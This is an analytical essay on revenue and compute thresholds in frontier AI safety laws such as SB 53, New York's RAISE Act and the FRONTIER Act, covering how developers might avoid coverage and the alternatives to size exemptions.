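Another concern in the essay is that large buyers could outsource regulated work to small, exempt companies. Under SB 53, a bank that wanted a frontier model without the upper tier's duties could hire an independent laboratory to train it. The payment would count as the laboratory's revenue, but a laboratory with one or two such customers would stay in the lower tier. At $139 million per contract for the chips alone, it would pass the $500 million threshold only with a fourth contract in the same year.

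## Whether carve-outs leave dangerous developers unregulated

Critics of carve-outs argue that a model's danger depends on its capabilities rather than its developer's sales, that exempt developers can build dangerous models, and that the duties they escape would reduce the risk. According to the available cost estimates, exempting challengers from the upper tier's duties saves them little money, so even a modest loss of safety could outweigh the benefit.

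*More on SB 53* argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." The essay attributes the carve-out to coalition-building by Wiener, because a legislature concerned about capabilities has no reason to ask about revenue.

A developer's size could still affect risk indirectly. A startup usually has fewer users, so fewer people can misuse its model. This greatly reduces everyday harms such as bad medical advice, which grow with the number of users, but does much less to reduce the risk of catastrophes, which may need only one determined user. A startup also has fewer people to test its model and guard its weights, which raises the risk.

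### Small firms in other industries

Lawmakers exempt small firms from many kinds of rules, and legal scholars have long argued over the practice. In *Does Size Matter?* (2004), Steven Bradford sets out the economic case for these exemptions. Compliance has economies of scale, so a rule can be worth its cost at a large firm but not at a small one. In *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998), Richard Pierce argues that small firms cause more than their share of problems such as pollution and workplace injuries, so special treatment favours the firms that do the most damage for their size.

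Bradford's case assumes that smaller firms do less harm, which fits frontier AI badly. A small factory can pollute only so much, but a startup's model could contribute to the same disaster as a large company's. Suppose the extra duties cost $1.6 million a year, the figure used earlier, and the disaster does $1 billion of damage, about the least that the state laws count as catastrophic. The duties are worth their cost if they cut the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 0.16 percentage points. This calculation doesn't depend on revenue, so the result is the same for a startup as for OpenAI. Publishing a safety framework may not reduce the chance by that much, but that objection also applies to the duties on large companies.

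### Newsom's veto message

In his message vetoing SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models, he argued, might prove just as dangerous, or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model. A large model would have to meet strict standards even if it only answered customers' questions, while a small one that helped run an electrical grid would be exempt.

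If small models are dangerous, the obvious remedy is to cover them too, rather than to cover no models at all. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier about the bill's chilling effect on small developers, and did not believe Newsom would have signed a stricter version. Michael Cohen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that Newsom could have asked Wiener for wider coverage at any point, or signed the bill and let the legislature extend it later. The journalist Kelsey Piper added that there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping barriers low for startups.

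Those replies deal with coverage but not with Newsom's preference for regulating uses. Mowshowitz answers, much as Ari Kagan did at the town hall, that a rule about uses won't stop a terrorist with a powerful model. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed. Newsom's concern about electrical grids and sensitive data is a good reason to pass other laws, and SB 1047 would not have prevented the state from doing so.

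Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which does no more to meet his objection. SB 1047 covered any AI model above its two thresholds, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). SB 53 covers only general-purpose models, so SB 1047 would have covered a specialised biology model trained with 10^26 operations for more than $100 million, but SB 53 does not. The difference is probably theoretical, since few developers would spend that much on a specialised model. One defence of signing SB 53 is that it requires little beyond disclosure, so the public has less reason to think the law has brought the technology under control.

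### How far smaller developers trail the leaders

Whether exempt developers can build dangerous models depends on how far they trail the leading developers. Comparisons between open and closed models are a useful but imperfect guide to that gap. Many smaller developers release open-weight models, but so do some very large ones, such as Alibaba.

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. For each new open model, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb (2026)) finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on an index of hard benchmarks, and counts the time between the two releases. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on a suite of benchmarks (CAISI (2026)). *How far behind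 are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them with private test data.

| Comparison | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 on an index of hard benchmarks, June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| General capability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
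| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks probably give the better estimate, because a developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro is three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests, a shorter lag than CAISI's estimate. A lag measured in months can also understate how far a model trails the leader. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60.

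None of these lags is long. If a leading laboratory's model first became able to give expert help with a biological weapon in January, an open model might do the same between April and November. That assumes dangerous abilities spread as fast as general ones.

A model that trails the leaders can still do damage through hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users, so the model could use them to find flaws that were still open. It produced attacks for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and they needed only one click from the victim. The attacks fall short of a catastrophe in the legal sense, but anyone who downloads the model gains a useful hacking ability.

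Z.ai's revenue was only $106 million last year, so it has at most the basic duties under SB 53 for GLM 5.3, and none if the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Open models have also become good enough for businesses to want them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

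### Reaching the same ability with less compute

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows how quickly the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls. Its pre-training took about 10^25 operations, by the earlier estimate, which would cost roughly $14 million at $2 per H100-hour. If CAISI is right that it trailed the frontier by eight months, it roughly matched the best models of August 2025, just after xAI released Grok 4. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $690 million at the same price.

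The fiftyfold difference exaggerates the general trend, because GPT-5 was about as good as Grok 4 despite being smaller. The figure also leaves out DeepSeek's experiments and later training. Even so, a model that no state law covers has roughly the abilities that the leading models had a little over a year ago.

Distillation is another cheap route, because the smaller model's developer doesn't pay for the larger model's training and the state laws don't count that training toward the smaller model's total. The first version of New York's RAISE Act was meant to close this route by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, or 1/28 of the 10^26 threshold.

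Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, called this rule a trap, giving the example of a startup with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write a full safety protocol. The example is wrong because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, which a startup with $30 million couldn't have done.

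The distillation rule's main weakness was that it was too narrow. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model as distilled only if its teacher was a full-size frontier model, so a model distilled from an already distilled one would not have been covered. It also defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique", in which a model learns to copy examples. If the teacher graded the student's answers during reinforcement learning, the developer could have argued that the rule didn't apply.

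Neither the amended act nor SB 53 has a distillation rule. SB 53's September 2025 amendments also excluded models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI would therefore not need to publish a transparency report in California for a small model distilled from its flagship, though that model might have many of the flagship's abilities.

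Training after pre-training makes compute an even weaker guide. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects more companies to reach the frontier, by more varied routes, if developers improve models through reasoning and other methods. A law aimed at the biggest pre-training runs would then miss some of these companies.

A shortage of pre-training data, which Caputo thought in early 2025 might come soon, hasn't yet stopped developers. Leading models then used around 15 trillion tokens of text, and DeepSeek has since pre-trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion. But his concern about other training methods still applies. The state laws now count reinforcement learning toward the compute total, but that stage can greatly improve a model while adding almost nothing to the total. The $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on R1's reinforcement-learning stage would buy about 2 × 10^23 operations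 at $2 per H100-hour, or 0.2% of the threshold.

This evidence counts more against the compute threshold than against the revenue threshold. A capable model trained with less compute than the threshold falls outside the state laws whether its developer has $5 million or $5 billion in revenue. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it endorsed SB 53, calling 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warning that some powerful models might not be covered.

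The revenue threshold matters for developers that train above 10^26 operations, and those with low revenue may be as advanced as their larger competitors. If Safe Superintelligence keeps to its plan of selling nothing until it has built superintelligence, and succeeds, a company in the lower tier could have the most dangerous model in the world.

### What the missing duties would have added

California and New York exempt smaller developers from fairly mild duties. Neither state's law bans releasing a dangerous model, so a startup in the upper tier could release one if its published framework allowed it.

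SB 53's findings, in AGORA's copy, state that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers" report consistently and sufficiently, so reporting has to be mandatory. New York's findings make the same point in almost the same words. Yet the framework duty applies only to large developers, most of which already publish frameworks. The duty would change more at startups, which are more likely to have none.

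Government tests give some evidence about developers outside the upper tier. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in both security and performance, and warned that their weaknesses could put app developers, consumers and US national security at risk. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, so its choice of what to test deserves some caution. Its November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is less one-sided. CAISI (2025) tested the model on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics, and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

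CAISI could run these tests without a law requiring cooperation because the developers had published the weights. For an open-weight model, outside tests can partly replace the risk summary that an exempt developer doesn't have to write, but they can start only after release, when nobody can recall the copies. For a closed model, outsiders can test only what the developer lets them use, and they can't test a model used only internally. SB 53's quarterly reports on internal use would be most useful from a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't have to send them.

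Open-weight models from exempt developers need the most care. Thinking Machines released its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling under a licence that lets anyone modify and reuse it, according to Tunguz (2026). If training Inkling took more than 10^26 operations, California required a page of basic facts about the model but no assessment of what people could do with it.

The FRONTIER Act would do better here. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, publishing a model's weights counts as a substantial modification if doing so calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Even a developer in the bottom tier would then have to publish a new transparency report.

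### Learning from the leaders first

Defenders of carve-outs reply that a model eight months behind the frontier is unlikely to have many unexpected capabilities, because the leading laboratories will already have built, tested and reported on something similar. Governments and companies can therefore prepare before cheaper copies arrive, they argue. The EU's Code of Practice relies on the same idea when it lets a signatory skip the Code's security commitment for a model weaker than one that anyone can download.

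The reply is strongest for abilities that society can prepare for. If the leading developers find in January that their models can break a common type of software, its makers have until summer to repair it. The reply is weaker when no quick defence exists, as with some biological weapons, because people would know about the threat but could not prepare for it in time.

The information large developers report may also not reach the people who need it. Under SB 53, a large developer's reports on internal use are confidential, and the developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. An exempt startup has no duty to read the published information or act on it.

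One developer's safeguards don't protect another developer's model. If a closed laboratory learns that its model can help with a cyberattack, it can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. When a smaller developer publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, anyone can run it without those controls.

The lower tier's duties are another answer to the claim that carve-outs leave developers unregulated. But the most useful duty, incident reporting, applies only after something has gone wrong, and developers below $500 million face no fine for breaching it.

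### Liability law

A developer exempt from the frontier laws can still face ordinary lawsuits. Both SB 53 and New York's amended act (New York State Senate, 2026) leave duties and remedies under other laws in place. Someone injured by a carelessly released model could sue its developer for negligence, whatever the developer's revenue. New York bars private lawsuits over breaches of the act itself, but not suits on other grounds.

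In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and common industry practice is evidence of what that requires. The frameworks published by leading developers could therefore raise the standard for exempt companies too. SB 1047 would have made the comparison explicit by requiring courts to consider how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of "comparably powerful models", whatever the size of the company.

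Lawsuits discourage carelessness least in the companies that the carve-outs exempt. Suppose an accident does $1 billion in damage and the developer has $50 million. It can pay only 5% of the damages, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. A company with $20 billion has far more to lose from the same accident, so it has a stronger reason to prevent it. Compulsory insurance would narrow this difference, but none of the three state laws requires it. Liability law also applies only after the harm has occurred, and proving that a particular downloaded model contributed to an attack could be very hard.

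### Staying small on paper

A developer might also try to stay exempt. By the earlier estimates, avoiding the upper tier saves perhaps $1.6 million a year, which would hardly pay for an elaborate restructuring. Secrecy is a stronger motive, since a large developer must publish its safety policy and tell the state about risks from the models it uses internally. Only California's law is in force, and it took effect in January 2026, so developers have had little reason to try yet.

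The simplest way for a large company to qualify for a carve-out would be to put its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The state laws prevent this by counting affiliates' revenue toward the developer's total, even when control is indirect.

The affiliate rule applies only if the large company controls the developer, and neither SB 53 nor New York's act defines control. Suppose a technology company owns 40% of a laboratory, supplies all its chips and buys most of what it makes. A court might or might not call that control. The EU's 25% rule for shareholders avoids that question.

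New York requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. That list would help the state find hidden affiliates, but a company that claims to be small doesn't have to file it.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate, read literally, leaves out a direct parent. A conglomerate that owns its laboratory through a holding company might therefore keep its own figures out of the size test by removing the holding company and owning the laboratory directly.

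SB 1047 had a stronger rule against evasion. It would have required courts to disregard the formal separation between related companies and hold them jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The rule did not affect which developers the law covered, but it would have made an empty subsidiary much less useful. Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended act has an equivalent, though SB 53 does require courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which the Attorney General could cite in challenging such a structure.

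### Splitting or selling a model

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Its compute test measures the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $125 million at $2 per H100-hour. A sister company then spends $28 million on another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on that model. The model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, which is above the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model, but neither company crossed that threshold itself. On the most natural reading, the model has no frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for it.

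Another reading of SB 53, which a reader of *More on SB 53* defended, would count the compute from the original training run toward the total of whoever finishes the model. That would close the gap, but it could also make a startup a frontier developer for lightly fine-tuning another company's frontier model. Cooley warns that later training can push a model over the compute threshold even if the original run stayed below it, but doesn't settle whose compute counts when two companies share the work.

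New York's law partly addresses this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The two sister companies could therefore count as a single developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and their combined revenue would presumably count as well. SB 1047 included the same phrase, but SB 53's definitions don't. The FRONTIER Act refers to an "entity" that has trained a frontier model, which leaves a similar loophole.

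Selling a model creates a different gap. Under New York's first RAISE Act, a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model became its large developer and took on the duties. The amended act defines a developer only as someone who trained a model or began to. A bank with $10 billion in revenue could therefore buy a finished model from a startup and run it without becoming a frontier developer, while the startup kept the basic duties for a model it no longer controls. If the bank bought the whole startup instead, it would become an affiliate and its revenue would count toward the size threshold.

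### Licensing and timing

Licensing can have much the same effect as a sale. If a laboratory lets a cloud company sell its model in return for 20% of the sales, the cloud company could sell up to $2.5 billion a year before the laboratory's own revenue passed $500 million. If neither controls the other, the laboratory stays in the lower tier, and the cloud company has no duties because it trained no model. A very widely used model could then have no published risk assessment.

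Moving a contract from December to January can delay a company's coverage by a year under the state laws, but normally by only about a month under the FRONTIER Act, which repeats its test every month. The Act's spending test would be harder to avoid this way, since a laboratory can't delay $1 billion of development without falling behind.

A company can build on another company's model without planning to avoid regulation. Cursor and Thinking Machines both had ordinary commercial reasons to use Kimi models, and on the most natural reading of the state laws, the compute originally used to train those models doesn't count toward either company's total.

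*More on SB 53* raises the concern that the original developer might have to report on changes made by others, because the law requires a new transparency report for each substantially modified model. That seems unlikely, since the duty applies to a developer that deploys the modified version, and the original developer usually doesn't. It is more likely that nobody will report the changes. A company that removes a frontier model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning has no duty to tell the state, however large the company is.

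## Changing the thresholds, and alternatives to exemption

Size carve-outs depend on thresholds that legislators set in advance. Thresholds that suit the models of 2025 may cover too many developers by 2030, or miss dangerous ones, so it matters who can change them and in which direction.

### Who can move each line

In California, only the legislature can change the thresholds. The Department of Technology can recommend changes once a year, starting with a report due on 1 January 2027. It took public comments until 1 June 2026 and plans to publish them with the senders' names. As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no recommendations (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

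The July 2025 text of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The September amendments replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, one of the changes that the committee says answered opponents' concerns. The law firm BCLP credits the yearly review with keeping the law current (*From Veto to Victory*), but the review can do that only if legislators act on the recommendations.

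SB 53 also sets the department's aims. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier, and "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier. Both aims are about position relative to the leaders rather than danger, so they are a reason to raise the compute threshold as the leaders' training runs grow. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

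A separate process may overtake the review. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout development. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), gives no size threshold. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

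New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The department doesn't appear to have proposed any rule on the thresholds yet, and it probably couldn't change them, because an agency generally can't override a definition in a statute. It could still settle some open questions, such as how to calculate gross revenue or what counts as control of an affiliate.

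Unlike these state agencies, the European Commission can amend its threshold of 10^25 by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The EU law gives better algorithms and hardware as reasons for an amendment, as Maldonado (2026) notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

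The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change its thresholds. The U.S. House text requires a review at least every two years. The thresholds are supposed to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must consider improvements in algorithms, which would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill only lets the Under Secretary "increase" it. If a review found that models trained with less compute had become dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

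| Law or bill | Who can change the thresholds | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | Anything, by passing a new law |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature | Anything, by passing a new law |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Raise or lower the compute threshold |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds |
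| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Raise or lower the compute thresholds, but not the dollar ones |

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, sent to California's expert working group, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) give three reasons for limiting such powers: companies can't plan for sudden changes, and agencies may extend a law far beyond its purpose or lack the expertise to choose well. They suggest fixed review dates, a capable and well-funded agency, and a clause stating the law's purpose. For example, an agency could be allowed to extend a law only to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. That would be a better safeguard against overreach than the FRONTIER Act's ban on lowering a threshold, because it would still allow a reduction when the danger justified one.

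### A dangerous ability that gets cheaper

Suppose that a model first becomes able to give expert help with a biological weapon in January 2027, that training it takes 3 × 10^26 operations, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for that ability to one third of the previous level each year. At $2 per H100-hour, the price used in the earlier calculations, training a model with that ability would soon fall below both thresholds.

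| January | Compute needed | Chip rental | Above 10^26 (US states)? | Above 10^25 (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 × 10^26 | $417 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2028 | 10^26 | $139 million | No, exactly on the line | Yes |
| 2029 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million | No | Yes |
| 2030 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million | No | Yes |
| 2031 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million | No | No |

The rate is an assumption, but it doesn't seem extreme, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly matched the leading models of eight months earlier with a small fraction of Grok 4's compute.

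Raising the threshold widens the gap. Suppose the Under Secretary raises it to 5 × 10^26 in January 2029 because hundreds of models have passed the old one. A startup that then trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations has no duties, since the compute threshold determines who is covered in every tier. With the algorithms of 2027, an equally capable model would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations, 12 times as many as the first model that could help with the weapon took.

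Lowering the threshold to keep covering models with a given ability would also burden startups. By 2031 the law would have to cover $5 million training runs, which many startups can afford. By The Future Society's estimates, full compliance would cost such a company about a fifth of what it spends renting chips.

A single compute threshold can't both stay at the frontier and keep covering a dangerous ability as developing it takes less compute, because the first requires raising the threshold and the second requires lowering it. Weil and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to become outdated, possibly in both directions at once, covering large harmless models and missing small dangerous ones.

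American export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and the controls were ineffective for several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

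### LawAI's four criteria

Weil and colleagues propose four criteria for judging how a law defines the models it covers:

- Risk-tracking: how closely does the measure follow the danger that the law addresses?
- Resilience to circumvention: how hard is it to avoid?
- Clarity: can a developer tell in advance that the law will cover it?
- Flexibility: does the measure stay accurate over time, or can someone easily update it?

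They rate training compute highly on the first three and lower on flexibility. The table extends the comparison to the other tests, based on the problems described in earlier sections.

| Test | Tracks risk | Resists circumvention | Clear in advance | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well, but less as algorithms improve | Fairly well, except through distillation or splitting the work | Yes, for most developers | Only if someone can change the number |
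| Training cost (SB 1047) | Much like compute | Less well, since the developer estimates the price | Not near the threshold | Poorly, because cheaper chips exempt larger models |
| Revenue (state laws) | Poorly | Fairly well, though a developer can delay sales or license its model | Not until the year ends | Little affected by technology, but inflation erodes it |
| Development spending | Better than revenue, but misses cheap methods | Less well, because firms divide up shared costs | Yes to the developer, less so to outsiders | Only if someone can change the number |
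| Tested capability | Best | Depends on who runs the tests | No | Well, if testers keep the tests up to date |

Revenue is the worst measure of risk, but legislators use it to judge what a company can afford, which none of the four criteria covers. A revenue test is therefore better suited to deciding who pays for safety work than which models need it.

Weil and colleagues list small businesses and startups with fragile funding among the groups a law might exempt, partly because an explicit exemption can end an argument over where to put a threshold. But they see less reason to worry about innovation in frontier development, where a few large companies receive large, stable investments, than in a field like health care, where many startups are trying to use AI.

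### Capability tests

A capability trigger places extra duties on a developer because of what its model can do. Weil and colleagues would pair it with a compute threshold, which would identify the models worth testing. For example, a law could require developers to test any model trained with more than 10^25 operations for the ability to help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. A startup whose model showed neither ability would have no further duties, while one whose model showed either would have the full duties regardless of its sales.

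Supporters of a capability definition want different amounts of regulation. Maldonado, who warns that current thresholds will burden harmless models, wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, write the definition with industry and update it regularly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would put strict federal standards on frontier developers. It would start with a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million a year in training spending, then move to a capability definition with CAISI's help.

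A capability definition can compare a model with the current leaders or with a fixed standard. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities uses the leaders, so a model that costs $5 million in 2031 would be too far behind them to be covered. The clause dropped from SB 1047 used a fixed standard, performance equal to a large model of 2024, and would have kept covering models that met it as they got cheaper. Once a dangerous ability becomes cheap, no definition can both follow the risks and stay limited to a small number of models, as Maldonado asks.

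The main weakness of a capability trigger is that it can't require a developer to secure a model or plan for its risks before training begins, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The results also depend on the tests used. Benchmarks for general-purpose models are hard to design, and a developer that wants to stay exempt has a reason to test lightly.

Screening also costs money. The Future Society puts the cost of in-house and outside testing for a model trained with 10^25 operations at about €621,000, or 5% of the model's chip rental. A narrower screening test might cost much less, but a startup would have to pay for it before learning whether it was exempt.

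In the United States, an agency would also need clear authority from Congress to choose the tests, because the courts' major questions doctrine prevents agencies from deciding matters of great economic importance without it. *Legal Considerations* warns that a court might therefore strike down an agency's switch from a compute threshold to a capability test, even if the agency could update the compute number. Federal rules also normally take between several months and several years to make, and an open model can catch up with the leaders in less time.

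The same paper describes a definition of covered models based on what regulators already know. American law treats a chemical as new if it is missing from a government list, and requires permission to make it. A similar AI law would cover models with unfamiliar abilities and stop covering them once regulators understood the risks. Most startups that trail the leaders would be exempt without any test of their size. But understanding how a model helps someone make a weapon doesn't stop it from helping, so this definition is better at finding new dangers than at controlling known ones.

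### A floor of duties for every frontier developer

The lower tier of the state laws already sets a floor of this kind. Legislators worried about exempt developers could raise it without changing the revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act would do this by requiring a risk assessment from every frontier developer.

The extra cost would be small for a company that can afford such a model. By The Future Society's figures, in-house testing costs roughly half a percent as much as renting the chips. Raising the minimum duties for smaller developers also gives companies less reason to stay below the revenue threshold, because they would avoid fewer duties by doing so.

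A floor helps only with developers that the compute threshold covers, so it would not cover the cheaper models in the table above. Newsom's recommendations could cover them by applying to "all AI companies", but they would then also cover startups that only fine-tune. If California requires independent testing at every stage, legislators will need to limit the requirement to developers of large or dangerous models.

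### Duties that grow with size

Legislators can also add duties in steps as a company grows, as the FRONTIER Act would with its three tiers. Weil and colleagues suggest, for example, that smaller developers file some reports without running the same evaluations as larger ones.

Spreading duties across several thresholds would weaken the cliff effect. On the earlier figures, a company facing a single jump in duties would be better off forgoing up to $5.3 million in sales to avoid it. With three equal steps, the company would be better off forgoing at most $1.8 million to avoid any one of them.

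That gain is modest, since the frontier developers likely to face these duties have little reason to hold back. Each step also gives lawyers another boundary to interpret, and developers must keep checking which duties they owe. Most importantly, the steps still depend on company size, so a laboratory with no sales would stay on the lowest step of a revenue scale whatever it built.

Relief could instead depend on a model's record. Weil and colleagues suggest that an agency might excuse a model from some duties if, after months of use, it has not materially contributed to the risk in question. This would work for common harms that appear quickly. For a rare catastrophe, a few months without incident are very weak evidence of safety, and if the developer has published the weights, the agency can't undo its decision by ordering the model off the market.

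### Grace periods

A grace period gives a growing company time to prepare. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish its safety framework and hire an auditor by 90 days after it first becomes large or one year after the act becomes law, whichever is later. The audit itself can come after that deadline. A company that becomes large on 1 February 2028, after the first year has passed, would have until 1 May. The 90 days run from when the company "first qualifies", so a company that drops out of the tier and returns gets no second grace period.

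A similar rule in SB 53 would soften its abrupt 1 January deadline and make the law clearer in LawAI's sense, without permanently exempting anyone. The financial relief would be small, since delaying $1.6 million of yearly costs by 90 days saves about $400,000.

A startup may need oversight most during the 90-day grace period, because it often crosses the threshold when its model suddenly becomes popular. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by keeping the lower tier's duties in place. A grace period that suspended every duty would be much harder to defend.

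### Public help with testing

If lawmakers mainly fear that small developers can't pay for safety work, the government could pay for some of it. Suppose four smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines and Moonshot, each released one model a year trained with 10^26 operations. By The Future Society's figures, paying for their outside tests would cost about $1.9 million in total.

ARI proposes something similar for a different reason. Government examiners would test every covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices, because ARI doesn't think a healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. Private verifiers could take over part of the work later, but the government would keep doing some examinations. The plan covers only "well-resourced" developers, so it would not help a startup below its thresholds.

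California has a smaller project called CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. SB 53 created a consortium to plan it. The plan is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists no filing. Free computing power would be of limited help to developers, since most of the cost of testing is specialists' salaries.

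Two other California laws may make those specialists easier to find. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

The main weakness of public help is the shortage of qualified testers. A state that hires them for startups may leave fewer for everyone else, including the regulators who must check the results. ARI expects government examiners to struggle to keep up with the number of developers and models as the industry grows, even if they keep their expertise. Public help also covers only the cost of finding dangers. A startup that learns its model can help with a cyberattack still has to pay for safeguards, and unless the law requires them, it can release the model without them.
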